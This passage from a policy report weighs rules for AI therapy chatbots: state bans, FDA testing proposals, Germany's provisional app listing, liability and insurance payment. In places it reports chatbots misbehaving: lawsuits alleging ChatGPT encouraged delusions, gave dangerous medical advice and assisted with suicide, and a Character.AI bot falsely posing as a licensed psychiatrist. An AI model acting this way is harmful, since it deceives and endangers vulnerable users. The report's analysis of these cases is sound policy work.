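Dixon Chibanda and colleagues (2016) tested the programme in 24 clinics in Harare with 573 people who had depression, anxiety or similar problems. Half the clinics offered the programme, and the others gave an improved version of their usual care, including assessment by a nurse and medication where necessary. After six months, 14 per cent of the people in the programme group still had symptoms of depression, compared with 50 per cent in the other group. This difference is larger than most chatbot trials have found, even though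 the comparison was tougher than a waiting list. The trial excluded people who intended to kill themselves, as many chatbot trials do.

Daisy Singla and colleagues (2025) found promising results in the United States and Canada, although a rich country might get less from the same programme if its patients already have better care or are less willing to confide in a neighbour. They randomly assigned 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers with depression to therapy from specialists or from nurses, midwives and doulas who had taken a short course. The women did about as well with either. The therapy was simple and helped them to plan and return to activities they valued, so the trial provides little evidence about treatments that need more skill, such as exposure therapy for trauma.

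Lay counsellors can start within weeks, and their main advantages are a much lower starting cost than psychologists and a far larger supply of people. They don't eliminate cost disease, because an hour of counselling still takes an hour of the counsellor's time. They also need supervision, which is often the scarcest part of such programmes.

AI could help train human carers, teachers and counsellors. Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training* that trainees practise with simulated clients, including suicidal ones, before they meet real people. Software could also pick out passages from recorded sessions for a supervisor to check, which would let each supervisor take on more trainees. In one study, trainees who got immediate feedback from AI used more reflective statements, in which a counsellor restates what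 the client seems to mean.

Thousands of American veterans have used one such system, HomeTeam, to practise supporting one another. Lawrence and colleagues report that users of its maker's training products are satisfied and feel more skilled, but they don't show that the people the veterans later helped were any better off. Four of the five authors work for Google or for ReflexAI, which sells this kind of training. Still, a bad reply from a simulated client harms nobody directly, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for this use of AI than for a chatbot that treats patients.

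### Software that frees staff time

AI note-taking is quick to introduce, but the time it saves is modest. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (2025), 238 doctors used one of two note-taking products or carried on as before. One product cut note-writing time by about a tenth compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. If notes take 30 per cent of a clinician's day, saving a tenth of that frees 3 per cent, enough for about one extra patient for every 33.

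Teachers save time as well. In a 2024 trial with 259 science teachers in England, those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31 per cent less time planning lessons for the classes in the study. They saved 25 minutes a week, which is useful but not enough to make up for a missing teacher.

Lawrence and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that making existing mental health staff more efficient would do little to close the workforce gap. Reducing paperwork could help more if it kept staff from quitting, but the trials have been too short to show whether it does. If relative costs grow by 2 per cent a year, a one-off saving of 3 per cent of staff time offsets about eighteen months of cost disease.

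## Which rules could protect safety while demand is high?

Training counsellors and raising carers' pay will take years, and demand for AI will stay high in the meantime. A safety rule for that period has to withstand pressure for exceptions from patients, companies and budget holders.

One way to judge a safety rule is by what happens if officials do nothing. If a company's temporary permission has a fixed end date, it expires unless an official decides to extend it and defends that decision. Without an end date, the product stays in use until an official acts to stop it, which may infuriate its users.

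| Rule | What it changes | Who enforces it | How it can fail under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or limit on use | Which services companies may offer | Licensing departments, attorneys general | Users move to products that the ban doesn't cover |
| Tests before use | The evidence needed before sale | Medical regulators | Companies relabel products, or regulators waive the test |
| Temporary access | How long an unproven product may stay in use | Regulators, insurers | Officials keep granting extensions |
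| Liability | The cost of causing harm | Courts | Families can't prove the cause, or the company goes bankrupt |
| Payment tied to results | Which products earn money | Insurers | Average results hide rare harms |
| Incident reporting | What regulators know | Regulators | Few people report, and nobody has time to investigate |
| Guaranteed route to a human | What happens in a crisis | Regulators, licensing departments | Too few people answer |

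### State laws on AI therapy

American states have moved fastest, mostly through their power to license therapists. Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy in 2025, while Utah and New York let chatbots operate under conditions, according to *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026). Five more states passed restrictions in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

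| State | Date | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Signed March 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not sell users' health details |
| Nevada | Signed June 2025 | No AI mental health care, including in school counselling |
| Illinois | Signed August 2025 | No AI therapy, and tight limits on therapists' use of AI |
| New York | In force November 2025 | Companion chatbots must detect signs of self-harm and refer users to a crisis line |
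| Tennessee | In force July 2026 | No AI may pose as a qualified mental health professional |
| Vermont | In force June 2026 | No AI may deliver mental health services independently |
| Maine | In force July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | In force August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on therapists' use of AI |
| Rhode Island | In force January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |

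Tennessee restricts what a chatbot may claim to be, so a company there can offer the same conversation if it describes the chatbot more modestly. Illinois goes much further and bars even licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Therapists may use AI to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

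Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but their effect depends on how officials count violations. Suppose 5,000 people in Illinois each pay a company $20 a month, or $1.2 million a year. One fine would hardly matter to that company, but the maximum fine for each user would total $50 million.

Illinois officials said the ban was meant to protect patients from unqualified AI and to protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers, according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). Protecting jobs could help prevent crowding out, but it would also be a reason to keep the ban even if a chatbot proved safe and effective. The law gives companies no way to earn an exemption with good trial results.

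Utah's law has the opposite weakness. It protects a company against claims that it practised therapy without a licence if the company writes a detailed safety policy and files it with the state. This rewards planning, but a policy doesn't show how the chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

### Could federal law override the states?

In November 2025, President Trump called for a single federal standard on AI, and the next month he signed an executive order to promote one (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His administration has also threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws it dislikes. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that passing it could cost the state $900 million. But officials have let states go ahead with child protection rules for companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses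 Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, would block some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would mainly affect rules for developers, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. ArcaMax reported that the draft exempts state laws on the use or deployment of AI models, so the therapy bans would probably remain in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects rules to keep differing between states after the midterm elections, though Congress could pass a federal standard.

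### Limits in schools

Journalists reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned generative AI for younger pupils. The city had also blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but it dropped that policy in May of that year.

A ban is easier to enforce on seven-year-olds in a classroom than on teenagers doing homework at home, where the Chinese study found signs of harm. Younger children also lose less from a ban, because the best results for AI tutors come from older pupils and adults. A ban at every age would rule out teacher-led lessons that use AI, like those in Sierra Leone.

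Nevada's law on school counselling lets staff use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to assess from a pupil's words whether the pupil is in crisis. This prevents a school with too few counsellors from using software in their place, but it also prevents a counsellor from using software as a second check, which might catch something a tired person had missed. Idaho, Utah and Virginia also passed laws on AI in education in 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

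### The FDA's proposed tests

A regulator can require companies to show that AI therapy works before they sell it. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might test medical products that use generative AI. The paper rates risk on two scales, one for how independently the product acts and one for how much harm a wrong answer could do.

The scale for independence has four levels, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*:

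- giving information without directing anyone
- telling someone what to do
- acting under a clinician's supervision
- acting alone

A chatbot may change levels during a conversation. It could begin by explaining what panic attacks are and, twenty messages later, tell the user to stop taking a medicine. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA raises this problem. The agency also asks whether products for patients need stricter treatment than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

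The FDA is considering a test of competence modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A product would first answer standard questions that measure its clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety. It would then undergo a clinical check, which could be a trial, a review of its answers by clinicians, or "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside normal care without affecting the patient.

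Shadow deployment works better for software that reads scans than for software that conducts therapy. A patient's next sentence depends on what the therapist has just said, so if a chatbot's replies are never shown to the patient, evaluators can judge each reply but not where the chatbot's own conversation would have led. Clinicians or actors could play patients to test longer conversations, though this can't show whether a real patient recovers.

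Exams are also weaker evidence about AI than about people. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that language models outperform physicians on licensing exams. But according to the FDA's minutes, he added that they fail to recognise impossible questions and still express high confidence. A company can also update the model behind a chatbot at any time, whereas a doctor's knowledge doesn't change overnight. The FDA is therefore asking how product makers should detect such updates, and whether to repeat the tests periodically.

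The paper also raises the idea of accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says earlier FDA guidance also allowed this, but the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it sets no requirements and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. It also notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which chatbots count as medical devices. For most people who confide in ChatGPT, whether it counts as a medical device matters more than the design of the test.

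### What the public comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two scales to assess risk. But it objects to sharp boundaries between categories, because a small difference in wording could bring much heavier requirements and companies would design products to stay just below the line. It also opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it.

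The Chamber would rather test particular tasks than certify general "competency", a word that could suggest human-like ability. Its members sell these products, but the advice is good. A chatbot that can teach breathing exercises may be unable to assess suicide risk, and a general pass mark would hide that difference.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for how safely their products perform. The providers argue that a product's maker is best placed to evaluate it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a machine that practises medicine doesn't fit clearly under either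 authority.

### Advice on AI therapists

The FDA's advisory committee had already considered AI therapy in more detail in November 2025, when the agency asked it about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The hypothetical patient had refused therapy, so the case was not about a shortage. An expert from the campaign group Public Citizen told the committee that the agency should ask why people with such serious diagnoses refuse standard treatment.

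The committee wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something stronger than a waiting list, exclude as few patients as possible, measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and count how often the software misses a danger sign. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision, and the chatbot would be given more independence in steps. These requirements would correct most weaknesses in existing chatbot trials but would make trials larger and slower.

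According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members saw more risk in selling the chatbot without a prescription. They were willing to consider this for people already diagnosed with mild depression. They thought letting the chatbot diagnose people was much riskier, because a diagnosis requires ruling out physical illness and other mental disorders. They were most worried about a product that would diagnose and treat several conditions by itself. Members discussed requiring trials to show that a chatbot working alone did as well as one with human involvement.

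Members of the FDA's advisory committee asked for stronger evidence for patients aged 21 or under, even though they acknowledged severe gaps in young people's care. They also worried that poorer children would get a chatbot while others saw a clinician. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA.

### Germany's provisional listing of health apps

Germany has tested a way to offer health apps before there is proof that they work. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps from an approved list, and public health insurers have to pay for them. An app with good evidence can join the list permanently, while one with only promising early data can join provisionally for 12 months, which the regulator can extend by up to another 12. The maker of a provisional app still has to meet rules on safety and data protection, and has to plan a study comparing people who use the app with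 people who don't.

According to the association of Germany's public health insurers, the regulator had listed 68 apps by the end of 2024, and only about one in five had proved a benefit by the time it was listed. Many of the apps treat depression, anxiety or insomnia, mostly with structured courses instead of open conversation. By a rough count, three in four of the provisionally listed apps with a final outcome proved a benefit. The others left the list, some because their makers withdrew them for commercial reasons. Most makers needed more than the original 12 months.

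The system therefore removes apps that fail, usually within two years. It protects insurers' money less well. Makers can largely set their own price in the first year, and have charged more than €500 per prescription on average, compared with a little over €200 after negotiations. They keep the first year's income even if the app later fails, so they have a reason to sell as much as possible before the result arrives.

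A maker can have "proved a benefit" by showing only that its app is better than no app, and a trial with a few hundred people can't rule out rare harms. This risk is tolerable for a scripted course on insomnia, but worse for a chatbot that writes its own replies to people with severe depression.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA has used a similar bargain for drugs since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness after showing an effect, such as a shrinking tumour, that probably predicts a benefit. The company then has to run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

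Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of more than six years:

| Outcome | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial | 20 | 43% |

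The FDA granted regular approval to 29 uses, but only 20 showed one of these benefits, so it must have converted at least nine without such proof. A temporary exception can therefore lower the final standard as well as the initial one. Over the period studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the delay can be. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until the agency withdrew approval in 2023. Some doctors and patients had argued for keeping it because there was no approved alternative. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and it simplified the withdrawal process.

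Germany's deadline partly explains its faster verdicts, but the comparison is not entirely fair because an app can change a depression score in three months, while a cancer trial may need years to measure survival.

### Expiry dates, caps and comparison groups

Both systems suggest features for any scheme that lets people use AI therapy before its maker has proved that it works. The most important is a fixed expiry date, which the TEMPO pilot lacks. An official could extend it once, but only if the trial was already recruiting on schedule. The company should also have to show in advance where its users would go if the product closed. A council could let people keep their place on the waiting list for a human therapist while they use the chatbot, so that they don't have to start again at the back if the chatbot closes.

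Enrolment caps limit the damage while researchers look for rare harms. If n people use a product and none comes to serious harm, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Suppose the regulator then raises the cap to k times as many people. The expected number of serious harms in the next stage is at most about

(3/n) × (k × n) = 3k

Raising a user cap tenfold, say from 3,000 to 30,000, risks up to about 30 serious harms. Doubling it to 6,000 risks about six, but reaching a million users then takes many more stages. Moving straight from 3,000 users to a million risks about 1,000.

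This works only if somebody finds out what happened to every user and later users resemble earlier ones. It also needs a comparison group. Among 30,000 Americans with average risk, about four die by suicide each year, so four deaths in a year among the same number of users could be a warning or the normal number. A service could choose its users at random from a waiting list and compare them with the people still waiting.

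The price should stay low until the company provides the proof, so that it loses money by delaying. Germany has done roughly the opposite. A low price would discourage some small companies from taking part, but a government could pay for the trial separately.

### Lawsuits and liability

Lawsuits can target general-purpose chatbots that medical regulators do not regulate. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has strong protections for young users and wants to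 work with states on industry-wide rules.

States don't always need a new law to bring such a case. Pennsylvania used its old medical licensing law against Character.AI after an investigator posing as a patient talked to a chatbot called Emilie. According to Lopopolo, Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. The state needs to prove only what the chatbot said, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a death.

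Liability makes a company safer only if the company expects to pay for the harm it does. Suppose a chatbot safeguard would cost $10 million a year and prevent 20 deaths a year, and each successful lawsuit costs the company $5 million. If every family would win, the safeguard would save the company $100 million a year in lawsuits. If only one family in 20 could prove that the chatbot caused the death, the safeguard would save $5 million, and a company that looks only at its own costs wouldn't buy it.

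Shortages make it harder to prove that a product caused harm, because the company can argue that the person had no other help and might have died anyway. A small company may also be unable to pay damages, which compulsory insurance could fix. Insurers would then have a reason to study which products cause harm, although they currently have little data for setting premiums.

Responsibility is also unclear when a clinician uses the product. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily told the FDA's advisers that the organisation using AI usually bears the liability, because technology companies have nothing like doctors' malpractice arrangements. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, thought developers should be mainly accountable when their tool directly causes harm. A clinic that skips the reviews it promised should share the blame, because otherwise the developer will pay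 for harm that resulted partly from the clinic saving on staff.

Many states considered bills on liability for harm from AI in 2026, but none had passed by the middle of the year, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Official approval may even make it harder to sue. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies could use an authorisation as a defence when harmed users seek compensation.

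### Paying for results

Insurers can decide which products spread by choosing which ones to cover, without banning any. At the advisory meeting, Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H said that insurers tend to cover prescription apps that the FDA has cleared but don't yet cover chatbots that work entirely on their own. Insurers also want evidence from ordinary use, because most people soon stop using digital tools.

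But insurers have a financial reason to prefer tools without human care. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the meeting that self-guided tools for depression and anxiety generally save money, while tools that combine software with human care increase total spending. This difference in cost will grow as clinicians' wages rise.

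Paying for results can counter this if the human version works better, but the payment has to depend on more than the average result. Germany now requires makers to link at least 20 per cent of an app's price to its results. A contract could also reduce the payment when more users deteriorate than in a comparable group, or when the company loses track of too many users. Without that second condition, the company benefits if its unhappiest users quit before they answer the final questionnaire.

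A fixed sum per patient rewards clinics for cutting the clinician's review short, so the review needs its own payment. An insurer could pay a fee for each completed review and raise it in line with clinicians' wages. That would bring back some of the cost that AI was supposed to remove, but the insurer would at least know what it was paying for.

### Incident reports

The FDA's advisers wanted both clinicians and patients to be able to report harm. Reports can reveal a new type of failure quickly, as users' complaints about Tessa did, but they are much less useful for measuring how common it is. Forty reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million, and many people won't report harm. Companies would also have to publish how many people use the product and for how long.

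Reporting rules also require people to read the reports. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, questioned how an understaffed FDA could monitor products that keep changing. Researchers from MIT suggested that companies give outsiders direct access to their models, so that independent teams could simulate crises and test each new version. This would spread the work without requiring anyone to read users' private conversations. Researchers would still need medical records and consent to learn what happens to users.

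### A guaranteed route to a human

The advisory committee suggested a one-tap button that connects users to more help. This is better than interrupting every sad conversation with a helpline number, since the users at greatest risk were the least willing to accept such referrals. New York requires companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of self-harm to a crisis line. By mid-2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

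The button is useful only if somebody answers. If staff had to step in as often as Therabot's did, a service with 10,000 users would need about 330 interventions a week. If each took half an hour, that would be 165 hours of work, or about five full-time clinicians. Even a tiny service needs about five to keep one on duty day and night, because a week has 168 hours.

Companies will be tempted to employ fewer licensed staff. When one of the FDA's advisers asked how to prevent this, Chase Chick, whose company sells an app with counsellors on call, said that rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users. A regulator could enforce a maximum waiting time more easily than a vague duty of "human oversight", because it could request a counsellor at three in the morning and time the reply. A service that exceeds the maximum should have to stop accepting new users until it hires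 more staff.

Requiring chatbots to have clinicians on call takes scarce staff away from the rest of the health service. But five clinicians on call can back up thousands of users, whereas the same five working as therapists might have 100 to 150 weekly clients between them.

### Do strict rules push people towards ChatGPT?

Rules on products built for therapy may send people to general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards. Newsday reported that some therapy apps blocked users in states with bans, while many of the laws didn't cover products like ChatGPT. Addressing the FDA's advisers, Jacobson argued against strict limits such as prescription-only access because so many people already use unregulated language models.

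Whether a ban does more harm than good depends on how many people switch and how much riskier the alternative is. Let s be the rate of serious harm from the specialised product, g the rate from a general-purpose chatbot, and d the share of users who switch after a ban. The ban increases serious harm if

d × g > s, or d > s/g

If the specialised product is half as dangerous as the alternative, a ban increases serious harm when more than half of the product's users switch. If the two are equally dangerous, a ban can't increase serious harm, even if everybody switches. Nobody knows s or g, and the trial that compared ChatMind with ChatGPT was far too small to estimate them. The formula also leaves out the benefits that people lose if they stop using AI altogether.

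One option is to regulate chatbots by what they do. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that language models regularly work as mental health tools, whatever their makers call them. Regulating them by use would close the loophole for apps that offer therapy under the name of "wellness". The rule is harder to apply when someone asks a general chatbot for help with an email and then starts talking about their marriage. If ChatGPT had to pass a full trial for treating depression, it might refuse to talk to that person, which may also be harmful. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation can effectively abandon someone in a crisis.

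A more practical response is to impose basic duties on every widely used chatbot and stricter ones on products that claim to treat illness. The rules could require all of these chatbots to pass independent tests with simulated users who are suicidal or losing touch with reality, including conversations that last for weeks. Only companies that promise treatment would have to prove that people recover. Specialised products would still have more requirements to meet than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT would no longer be exempt. Lawsuits and New York's rule for AI companions already push in this direction, though unevenly.

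Governments can also make tested products easier to get. Allowing companies to sell specialised mental health chatbots isn't enough to attract users. Britain has no ban on them, but most people there who used a chatbot for their mental health chose a general-purpose one. An insurer or health service could offer a proven product free while people wait for a therapist. That would give makers a reason to pay for trials, which Woebot's closure suggests they otherwise lack.

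Researchers could measure how many people switch after a ban. Maine's law took effect in July 2026, Colorado's in August, and Rhode Island's will follow in January 2027. Surveys before and after those dates, in these states and in similar ones without a ban, could show whether people moved to ChatGPT, found a therapist or stopped looking for help.
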